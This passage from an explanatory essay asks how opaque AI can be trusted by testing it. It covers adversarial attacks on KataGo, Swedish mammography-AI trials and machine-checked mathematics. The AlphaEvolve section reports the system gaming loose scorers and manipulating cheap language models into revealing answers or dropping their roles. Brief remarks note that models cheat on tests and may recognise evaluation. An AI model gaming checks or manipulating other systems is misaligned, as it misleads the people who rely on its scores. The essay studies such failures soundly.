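The researchers trained a new adversary against this repaired version of KataGo, and it found a more serious fault. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo has many chances to save its stones but doesn't take them, and the adversary captures the whole ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 per cent until just before the capture, often one move before.

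The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers before each move. At 4,096 visits, when KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players, the adversary won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, because it has learned very little about Go except how to beat KataGo.

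Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a very large advantage. Other players have used the trick against several other leading programs. This is a second case of people learning a machine's strategy from examples, and win rates are much clearer evidence of this than a few puzzles. However, the strategy works only against opponents with the fault.

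Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited either fault before. The ring fault had not shown up in training either. KataGo learned by playing itself, which did not prepare it for every opponent. In theory, an ideal form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training falls short of that ideal. A long run of wins shows how a program does against the kind of opponents it has met, but is little evidence of how it would do against one who is looking for a weakness.

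The attack also supports part of Shen's case for testing from outside, because Wang and colleagues found the fault by running the network, without reading its weights. But they had to build a program for the purpose and use about 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's training. Ordinary test games would probably never have revealed the fault.

### Repairs that lasted until the next attack

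In December 2022, David Wu, KataGo's main developer, began training it against the ring attack by starting about one self-play game in a thousand from a position in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won only about 6 per cent of its games against a KataGo network that did hardly any search, and none when the network used 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, and its win rate rose again as it used a slightly different version of the attack. They also trained it against a KataGo network from December 2023 and report the results on *Adversarial policies in Go*.

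| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary | Games the adversary won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 4,096 | Original | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | 32 | Original | 0% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | Retrained | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | Retrained | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | Retrained | 27% |

The May 2023 figures for 32 and 100,000 visits come from only 50 and 40 games, respectively. The repair did force the adversary to use more computing power for each gain in its win rate than it had needed against the old network. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training of this kind, KataGo might take too much computing power to exploit.

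Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Go should be a favourable place to try them because programs play it far better than people, an attacker has few legal moves to choose from, and there is no built-in conflict between playing well and being hard to exploit, unlike in Tsipras's model of image classification.

The first defence was the same as Wu's, training on positions that people had constructed to show the attack. The second was an arms race, in which the researchers trained a new adversary, trained KataGo against it, and repeated the process. The resulting program beat the original adversary but lost to a variant of the ring attack 90 per cent of the time. Training that variant took 26 per cent of the computing power used to train the defended program. Another attack needed only 5 per cent and won 81 per cent of games,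 though it did worse when the program searched more. An earlier version of the study, *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), describes an adversary that used a slight variant of its old strategy and needed 8 per cent of the computing power spent on the defence.

The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring patches. A ring of stones can stretch across much of the board, so some people suspected that such a network has trouble recognising it as one group. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. The original attack still worked when this program did little search. In *Beyond the Board* (2024), the team reports that a retrained adversary also beat the program when it searched enough to play at a superhuman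 level.

None of the three defences withstood an adversary that could adapt to it. The researchers also found an unrelated fault, which they called the gift attack. KataGo offers its opponent two stones for no apparent reason, then tries to recapture and cannot, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. The opponent uses the free move to rescue a group that had looked dead.

### Whether knowing the cause would have helped

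The passing fault was easy to repair because the researchers could specify exactly which moves to forbid, without knowing why the network passed. No equally simple rule would stop the ring attack, since surrounding an enemy group is often good play. KataGo has to recognize when its own ring is in danger, and its developers can only train it on examples and hope it learns the general idea. The retrained adversaries suggest that it learned something narrower.

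Something similar happened with the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern that earlier Go programs played badly. KataGo's developers fixed the problem by training on hand-built positions. The team's transformer program was not trained on those positions, and according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the weakness seems to have returned in a game against the professional Ryan Li. The developers had corrected one network's play without finding out why such programs make the mistake.

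Wang and colleagues found some evidence of where in the network the ring fault lies. They compared KataGo's activations on two boards that differed by a single stone, which completed a ring on only one of them. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but in layer 26 a few channels (groups of units that compute the same feature all over the board) differed sharply. They then compared the old network with one that Wu had trained against the attack, and found a similar pattern of differences in the same channels, so Wu's training probably changed the part of the network involved in the fault.

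This locates the fault roughly, and Wang and colleagues offer it as a starting point for further work. They do not say what the channels compute or why the result is wrong for rings. An engineer who knew both could check whether a repair had changed the faulty calculation or only its result on familiar positions. At present the only way to check is to train another adversary.

The transformer experiment shows how a theory about the cause can guide a repair. If convolution alone had been responsible, changing the network would have removed the fault. Because it didn't, the team now suspects a more general cause, such as self-play or the nature of Go. But nobody has compared a repair based on a known cause with one based on more training, so the claim that understanding would have made this repair easier is plausible but untested. A repair based on the ring fault's cause would not have prevented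 the gift attack, which doesn't need a ring.

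## Breast cancer screening: trust earned by clinical trial

In medicine, randomized trials are an established way to test treatments that nobody fully understands. Researchers give the treatment to a randomly chosen half of the patients, treat the other half as usual, and compare the results. Because chance alone decides who gets the treatment, a difference too large to be luck must come from the treatment, even if nobody can explain how it works. Swedish researchers have tested an opaque neural network for breast cancer screening this way on more than 100,000 women. Their trial is among the strongest evidence for trusting such a system on its results alone.

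### What the software decided and what radiologists decided

Sweden invites women aged 40 to 74 to have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every 18 months to two years. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, although about 995 of every 1,000 women screened have no detectable cancer. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could identify the mammograms that need two readers.

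Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the procedure in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. A commercial network called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. If it was 8 or higher, they could also switch on marks around suspicious spots after first looking at the mammogram without them.

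The radiologists, rather than the software, decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. The researchers told them to recall women the software ranked in roughly the top 1 per cent of risk, unless the alarm was obviously false. The radiologists recalled only 38.9 per cent of this group, so they were not simply following the software.

Having fewer people read the mammograms might have led to missed cancers, so the researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if radiologists using the software found only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The rate was 6.1, compared with 5.1 for the usual two radiologists. That difference could have been due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, notes that the researchers reported it only as evidence that detection had not declined.

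*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for all the women.

| | With the software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
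| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists using the software found 29 per cent more cancers with 44 per cent fewer readings, and raised only seven more false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

### Cancers that appeared between screenings

When the software marks a suspicious spot, the radiologist can check it, and if she is still worried after more tests, a biopsy shows whether there is cancer. But nobody does a biopsy on a woman with a low score and a normal-looking mammogram. If both the software and the radiologist have missed a tumour, the mistake may go unnoticed until the woman finds a lump.

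An interval cancer is one that appears after a clear mammogram and before the next one. Such cancers tend to be aggressive, and the trial's main measure was how many occurred. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with two radiologists. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the case counts as 82 and 93 and describes the result as fewer missed cancers.

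The difference is too small to establish that. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data fit anything from a 35 per cent fall to an 18 per cent rise. The researchers had set out to show that the software would not raise the rate by more than 20 per cent, and they narrowly succeeded.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, did improve by more than chance would easily explain:

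with the software: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

with two radiologists: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

However, sensitivity can make a screening method look better than it is. Random allocation should have put about the same number of women with cancer in each group, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the software group and 355 in the other. Radiologists using the software found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer turned up later. Luck may account for some of the gap. Some of the additional cancers were probably slow-growing ones that two radiologists would have found at the next screening. Others might never have harmed anyone, and finding them leads to needless treatment.

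Hernström and colleagues found evidence on both sides of this question. They found no increase in the lowest grade of in situ cancers (those that have not grown into the surrounding tissue), which is the kind most likely to be harmless. But among invasive cancers, the number of lowest-grade cases rose the most, from 67 to 100. Screening is meant to prevent deaths, which MASAI did not count. Interval cancers are a closer proxy for deaths than the number of cancers found, and on that measure the trial showed only that the software did about as well as a second radiologist.

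In the trial, radiologists using the software found fewer invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be faint on a mammogram, than those working without it (31 compared with 40). This may be chance. Hernström and colleagues considered whether the software tends to give these cancers low scores, but an earlier study did not support the idea. If the shortfall is real, the trial revealed a fault but not its cause. Engineers could train the network on more lobular cancers and test it again, or try to find out what it responds to in such images.

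### Software as an independent reader

In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a study that tested what would happen if software replaced one or both of the first readers. The software was a neural network made by the company Lunit, which paid some of the hospital's costs.

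Two radiologists and the software each independently read mammograms from 55,581 women in Stockholm. If any of the three flagged a case, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then count what each combination of first readers would have found.

| First readers | Women sent for discussion | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 |
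| One radiologist and the software | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 |
| The software alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 |
| Two radiologists and the software | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 |

The software alone found almost as many cancers as two radiologists, with about half as many recalls. It missed 23 cancers that a radiologist caught, but found 19 that both radiologists missed. In all 19 cases, it had marked where the biopsy found the tumour. This is good evidence that it was responding to the tumour and not to a clue elsewhere in the picture, like the metal tokens on the chest X-rays. Nobody had to follow the network's calculation to get this evidence.

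The figures for the software alone still depend on radiologists, who dismissed most of its false alarms in the discussions. The study also cannot compare interval cancers, because all three readers saw every woman's mammogram. MASAI therefore provides stronger evidence, although it tested a more cautious use of the software. A much larger German study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, covered 463,094 women. However, its radiologists chose when to use the software, so the mammograms they read with it may have differed from the rest.

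### Medicine's unexplained treatments

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that insisting on explanations from medical AI holds it to a higher standard than the rest of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the physics well. Doctors' knowledge of disease is much less complete, so the result of a careful trial is often more reliable than the theory behind the treatment.

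Mistaken theories have also harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they believed this made the disease less likely to return, but trials eventually showed they were wrong. London adds that a doctor's judgement is opaque too. She may be unable to say how she weighed a patient's age against other illnesses, and her accuracy is harder to measure and improve than a program's. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that it brings some compensating benefit.

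London also reinterprets the pneumonia case. A network that rates asthmatic patients as low-risk correctly predicts who will die under the usual care. It goes wrong only if a hospital uses it to decide who needs that care. He proposes approving each system for a specific use, as regulators approve drugs, and only after researchers have tested it for that use. London describes the error well, but someone still has to notice that the two uses differ, and the pneumonia team noticed because they could read a rule. MASAI avoided the problem by testing the software in the job it would do. A similar trial of the pneumonia network would have endangered asthmatic patients, whereas the Swedish researchers could limit the danger by having a radiologist read every mammogram.

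Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, similarly says in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that "judicious testing should be enough." He gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in hospital partly from visits by a priest. Doctors who learn this may stop trusting the model, even though its predictions are accurate and could help them decide when to call the family. But he thinks the law should require a causal explanation when software automatically denies people jobs, bail or loans.

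Durán and Jongsma (2021) offer a philosophical argument for relying on testing in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* They start from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. On this view, a nurse is justified in believing a good thermometer without knowing how it works. Similarly, evidence that an algorithm is reliable can justify a doctor in believing its results, and she can have that evidence without knowing how the algorithm works.

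Being justified in believing a result does not by itself justify acting on it. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) accept some of the argument but see this gap as a reason for continued concern. For example, software may reliably identify a small tumour in a frail woman of 80, but whether to operate also depends on what she wants and how long she is likely to live. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma list among their critics' main concerns that reliability may be necessary but not sufficient for trust.

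### Explanations for a single patient

Doctors would need trials less if they could get a good explanation of each result, but Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to support decisions about individual patients. They called this a "false hope" and recommended thorough testing instead. As with the chest X-rays, a heatmap shows where a network responded but not what it responded to. Researchers can investigate by running the network on thousands of other images, which a radiologist with one patient cannot do.

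According to *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report on a talk by Ghassemi, explanations are better used to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. This fits the apartment experiments, where seeing the weights helped the researchers but not the participants.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that an explanation can be useful without reproducing a network's reasoning. Even an approximate explanation may help doctors understand how the system behaves and justify their decisions, and may make doctor and software more accurate together. Researchers could test the claim about accuracy in a trial that gave all the radiologists the software's scores but only half of them its marks. MASAI can't test it, because the radiologists who used the software had both.

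### When the software or the clinic changes

The comparison with drugs is weaker once a trial is over. An aspirin tablet contains the same molecule wherever a patient buys it, and human biology changes very slowly. Some drugs do become less effective, as antibiotics do when bacteria evolve, but software can change much faster. Its maker can release a new version, and hospitals can use it with new scanners or on different populations, as happened with the X-ray networks that failed at new hospitals. In MASAI, 16 radiologists at one centre used one version of one program with one manufacturer's scanners.

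That program has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1 per cent. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, at 44.5 per cent compared with 45.0. The update looks like an improvement, but the trial tested radiologists working with the old version.

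The clinic can also differ from the data that developers used to set up the software. Dembrower and colleagues used mammograms from 2012 to 2015 to choose the score at which their network would raise an alarm. They aimed for one radiologist and the software to find 2 per cent more cancers than two radiologists. The increase was 4 per cent by the study's main count, although its discussion gives 6 per cent. This error did no harm, but an equal error in the other direction would have meant missed cancers. They also wrote in 2023 that hospitals had no quality-control procedures for detecting when a gradual change in the data was affecting such software.

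Lång and colleagues expect differences between programs to matter less than differences between radiologists. They plan to keep the trial's mammograms so that they can run updated versions on them and compare the new scores with the known outcomes. This would be much cheaper than another trial and could catch an update that gives low scores to known cancers, but it could not show how radiologists would react to the new scores. So they also want hospitals to monitor the software in use, and they warn that good results may lead radiologists to rely on it too heavily.

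### How much a clean record can certify

Even if nothing changes, a large trial can miss a rare fault. Suppose a system has handled n independent cases without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, statisticians commonly set this chance at 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

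If a system handles 50,000 cases without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is 3/50,000, or 6 per 100,000. A country that used the system on a million women a year could not rule out 60 failures a year.

| Cases without a failure | Upper bound on failures per million |
|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 50,000 | 60 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 |

Screening can miss a cancer only in a woman who has one, so even a large trial may include few relevant cases. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers among the 53,043 women in MASAI's software group. If 20 of those cancers had been of a rare type and the radiologists had found every one, the upper bound on the rate of missing that type would still be about 14 per cent. The group also included 51 women with a moderate hereditary risk of breast cancer. Screening found no cancer in them, so the trial provides almost no evidence about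 how well the software detects cancer in such women.

The formula assumes that the tested cases are independent and resemble future cases. If a fault depends on the make of scanner, 53,043 women examined on one make count as closer to one independent case than to 53,043, because the software will tend to work for all of them or fail for many. The formula also assumes that the system stays the same, so strictly, n returns to zero after an update. Engineers may be justified in keeping some of the earlier evidence, but only if they know what the update changed and how that affects the results, which requires some understanding of the system.

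Finally, the formula assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. This is reasonable for a mammography network, which receives an image and returns a score, but not for language models that can recognize a test. The assumption is less certain for the radiologists in MASAI, who knew which group each mammogram belonged to and might read less carefully once the software becomes routine.

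## Machine-written mathematics: proofs checked without being understood

A computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. If the proof passes, the theorem holds whether the steps came from a mathematician, a neural network or a guess. By contrast, a clinical trial can estimate how often screening software misses a cancer, but nobody can check every mammogram the software clears. Mathematics is therefore the strongest example for people who think AI systems can be trusted without anyone following their reasoning.

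### What a proof checker does

A computer can check a proof only if the claim and the proof are both in a formal language, where every symbol has one exact meaning. Many AI systems use a formal language called Lean. In Lean, the claim that adding a number to zero gives the same number looks like this:

`theorem zero_left (n : ℕ) : 0 + n = n`

Here (n : ℕ) means that n can be any natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on), and the claim is that 0 + n = n. It needs a proof because Lean defines addition in terms of the second number, so that a + 0 is a, and a + (k + 1) is (a + k) + 1. The usual proof is by induction, which shows that the claim holds for 0 and that whenever it holds for a number k, it also holds for k + 1.

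For 0, the goal is 0 + 0 = 0, which follows directly from the definition. For k + 1, the goal is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The left side equals (0 + k) + 1 by definition, and this equals k + 1 by the assumption that 0 + k = k.

A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the finished proof follows from a short list of logical rules. The program that searched for the proof may be enormous and full of errors, but at worst it produces a proof that the kernel rejects. Only the kernel has to be right, and experts can read its code. Programmers have also written independent versions that re-check the same proofs. People still need to make sure that the file contains no use of the keyword "sorry", which marks a gap to fill in later, and no new axioms, because an author who adds the theorem itself as an axiom can prove it in one line.

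### How AlphaProof searches for proofs

The best-documented system that finds such proofs is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*. Like the chess program AlphaZero, it learns by combining a neural network with search, but it tries proof steps instead of moves. In the example above, choosing induction replaces one goal with two. The search succeeds when no goals remain.

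AlphaProof needed far more training problems than people had written in Lean. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), a language model translated about a million problems, from school exercises to Olympiad questions, into Lean statements, and AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements in all. A bad translation does little harm at this stage, because proving the wrong statement is still practice. For a very hard problem, AlphaProof trains further on variants of that problem alone.

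At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof and a geometry program solved four of the six problems. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives their score as 28 points out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and the programs took much longer than the contestants. Science Media Centre Spain's *An AI system could win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad* (2025) quotes the team's account, which mentions "several days of computation". Newer systems do better. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) lists two that solved all 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam, a difficult contest for university students.

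*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* concludes that kernel checking completely eliminates "hallucinations" and faulty reasoning. This is true of the proof, but a correct proof is useful only if the statement it proves means what its author intended.

### A true theorem that nobody meant

Lean also accepts this theorem:

`theorem stops_at_zero (n : ℕ) : n - (n + 1) = 0`

Most people would expect the answer to be −1, but the natural numbers don't include −1. Subtraction in Lean must give the same kind of number it starts with, so Lean's designers made subtraction stop at zero. If the author writes ℤ (the integers, which include negative numbers) instead of ℕ, Lean will accept a proof that the answer is −1. Both theorems are correct, and the kernel cannot determine which one the author meant.

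Suppose a bank wants a proof that its payment program never overdraws an account. An engineer writes the requirement as balance − payment ≥ 0 and makes both amounts natural numbers, which can't be negative. If a customer with $50 pays out $80, Lean calculates 50 − 80 = 0, and the requirement holds. It would hold for any program, even one that never checks the balance, so a valid proof of it wouldn't show that the program prevents overdrafts.

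To find this mistake, someone has to read the statement and know how Lean subtracts. Studying the proof system would not reveal it. The engineer can also test the statement by trying to prove it about a program that she knows overdraws accounts. If the proof succeeds, the statement is wrong. The same test catches requirements with contradictory assumptions, because anything can be proved from a contradiction.

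### Systems that exploited loose scoring

AI systems have exploited such gaps when the checker was looser than Lean. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve has a language model write many variants of a program, scores their output with a checker that people supply, and builds new variants from the best. It matched the best known answers to most of the problems and improved on several. It also exploited flaws in the scoring, which the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon".

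In one problem, AlphaEvolve had to find a curve that made a certain ratio as large as possible. The checker estimated the areas in this ratio numerically, and AlphaEvolve always proposed a wildly irregular curve for which the estimate was wrong. The resulting scores were above 0.411, which mathematicians had already proved no curve can exceed. In a simpler example of the same error, a curve with height 1 at each of 100 sample points and height 0 everywhere else encloses no area, but a checker that averages the 100 heights gives it an area of 1. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only curves made of flat steps of a fixed width, whose areas a computer can add up exactly.

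Language models were even weaker checkers. In one game, AlphaEvolve had to identify a hidden formula by questioning a cheap language model, and it learned to trick the model into revealing the formula. In a logic puzzle, it found a perfect strategy within minutes, but the strategy earned an average of only $83 out of a possible $110 because the cheap models playing the characters misunderstood the questions. AlphaEvolve earned the full $110 when it cheated by manipulating the models into dropping their roles.

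In another case, which involved no trickery, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve a problem from the 2025 Olympiad. The goal is to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 by 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. The researchers asked for a method that works on a grid of any size, but they scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 2,025 (45 × 45). AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for those sizes but was unreliable on others.

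Lean would have ruled out the false areas because it defines area exactly. It would not have helped with the grids if the researchers had asked for a proof about perfect squares only. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) therefore leaves mathematicians to design scores that reflect the mathematics they intend.

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its two versions

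The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an internal AI system had proved that such a breakdown is possible, and published a written proof with a version in Lean. The programmer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI as saying that the system took 88 hours to find the proof, and that the model GPT-6 Astra took 17 more to put it into Lean and verify it.

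Mathematicians believe the 166-page proof is correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). The Clay Institute had not accepted the proof when International Business Times published *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, and OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

In October Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, showed that the Lean proof does not follow the written one. One of their examples concerns an operation, N⁻¹, that the proof applies to a function F. Both versions limit the size of the result and its first m derivatives (its rates of change, their rates of change, and so on):

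written proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C · ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean proof: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K · ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

C and K are constants that do not depend on F. The Lean version is weaker because it needs a limit on one more derivative of F.

The difference comes from the method. Both proofs break F into waves, each with a frequency k on a two-dimensional grid. The operation can enlarge a wave by a factor of roughly 1 + |k|, while each extra derivative of F lowers the upper bound on that wave's size by about the same factor. With four extra derivatives, the total is at most a constant times Σ 1/(1 + |k|)³. The number of grid points about r from the centre is roughly proportional to r, so the sum behaves like Σ r/r³ = Σ 1/r², which is finite. The Lean proof uses a fifth derivative, which raises the power from three to four, and that sum is also finite.

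Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean check confirms the theorem but not the argument in the paper, though they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. To illustrate the difference, they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof of a claim about x³ − x² − x + 1 and asked for the same argument in Lean. The false proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might think that the original argument was sound.

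They also argue that translating mathematics faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This claim is about all possible texts, and experts can still compare one paper with one Lean file, as they did themselves.

According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the written paper resembles an after-the-fact explanation of an opaque model. It may be correct and instructive, but it does not describe the proof the computer checked.

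### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, mostly produced by one unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Only about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal proof, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and accepts that some results without formal proofs could be flawed.

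Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the three papers for errors in less than 24 hours. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a wrong sign invalidated the argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, correcting proofs, citations and the statements of some results. The proof checker Lean would catch a wrong sign in a proof if the formal version followed the written one line by line.

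Mathematicians had not confirmed the collection's main claims when it came out, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Infobae's account from the end of November still gives predictions rather than a count of confirmed results. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious. He worries most about proofs without a Lean version. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI rubbish, while Michael Douglas of Harvard saw the start of a new era.

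Readers of a manuscript with no formal proof must either follow the argument or rely on the model's record, and OpenAI has published too little to establish that record. It posed about 4,000 problems to the model and chose which results to release. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. It would also help to know how often trying to put a written proof into Lean exposed a mistake.

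Formalizing every proof may not be possible yet. In 2025 Georgiev's team used AlphaProof to formalize a proof about certain three-dimensional sets of points. The four-dimensional proof used more advanced mathematics and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's latest claim. In late October the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is keeping it private while five physicists decide what to do with it.

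### Whether a proof that nobody can survey is enough

Mathematicians argued about unreadable proofs long before neural networks could write them. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries have different colours. They reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. A computer worked through these for over a thousand hours, doing a calculation that no person could repeat.

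The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, he argued, a proof had been something a mathematician could survey from beginning to end. Belief in the theorem depended partly on evidence that a machine had worked properly, as belief in a laboratory result does. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that this need is not part of what makes something a proof.

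Lean supports Teller's view on trust. Appel and Haken had written a program for one theorem, and an error anywhere in it could have invalidated the result. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean, whose small kernel had already checked many other proofs. Tymoczko could still answer that trusting a kernel means trusting a machine, but a long human proof also requires trust in people, who get tired and overlook mistakes, and the kernel is probably safer.

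The mathematician William Thurston made a different objection in 1994. He thought people were uneasy about the four-colour proof because they wanted to understand why the theorem was true, not because they much doubted it. He saw the purpose of mathematics as advancing human understanding. He drew on his own early work on foliations, a way of slicing up geometric spaces, where he had proved theorems so quickly that other people left the field. He came to think that he had given them results without the ways of thinking that had produced them.

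The reaction to the Navier–Stokes proof fits this view. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians who tested AlphaEvolve, told NPR that the paper "is not written for humans" and does not yet teach mathematicians much, though he thinks it could after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would probably give researchers new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could improve models of turbulence and aircraft lift. If a proof settles the prize question without supplying those tools, the larger problem that made the question worth a prize remains unsolved.

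Machine results can lead to understanding when people work on them further. Georgiev, Terence Tao and colleagues report that two of AlphaEvolve's constructions inspired separate papers by Tao. Other constructions have been hard to interpret. On one problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known value from about 0.902 to 0.961 with a curve made of 50,000 steps, so irregular that the researchers found it difficult to plot. A computer can confirm the value, but it is hard to see what anyone could learn from the curve.

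### Few tasks have a checker this strong

*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* points out that this kind of knowledge is available only where there is a reliable evaluator, as there is for proofs and algorithms. Ordinary software only partly qualifies. Engineers can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but few programs have one. Most developers rely on tests, which cover only some cases and which language models sometimes pass by cheating.

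A strong checker also helps with part of debugging. When a Lean proof fails, Lean reports the step that does not follow, so an engineer can locate the error without knowing how the model produced the proof. Mammography has no such checker, because nobody can write "this woman has a cancer that needs treatment" as a formula for a computer to verify.

Machines might be able to check the results of some tasks if people first agreed on what to check. For example, a programmer could prove that tax software follows a formal version of the tax code. But someone would first have to decide what the law means by a "home office", and if a lawyer disagreed with that interpretation, a proof checker could not settle the dispute.

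## Reasoning written in words: what it reveals and what it costs

Language models do most of their work on tasks that no proof checker can verify, such as planning a project or repairing a large program. But many models write a readable chain of thought before they answer. Developers introduced chains of thought to improve answers, and only later used them to find out what a model was doing and why.

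### Why hard problems require written steps

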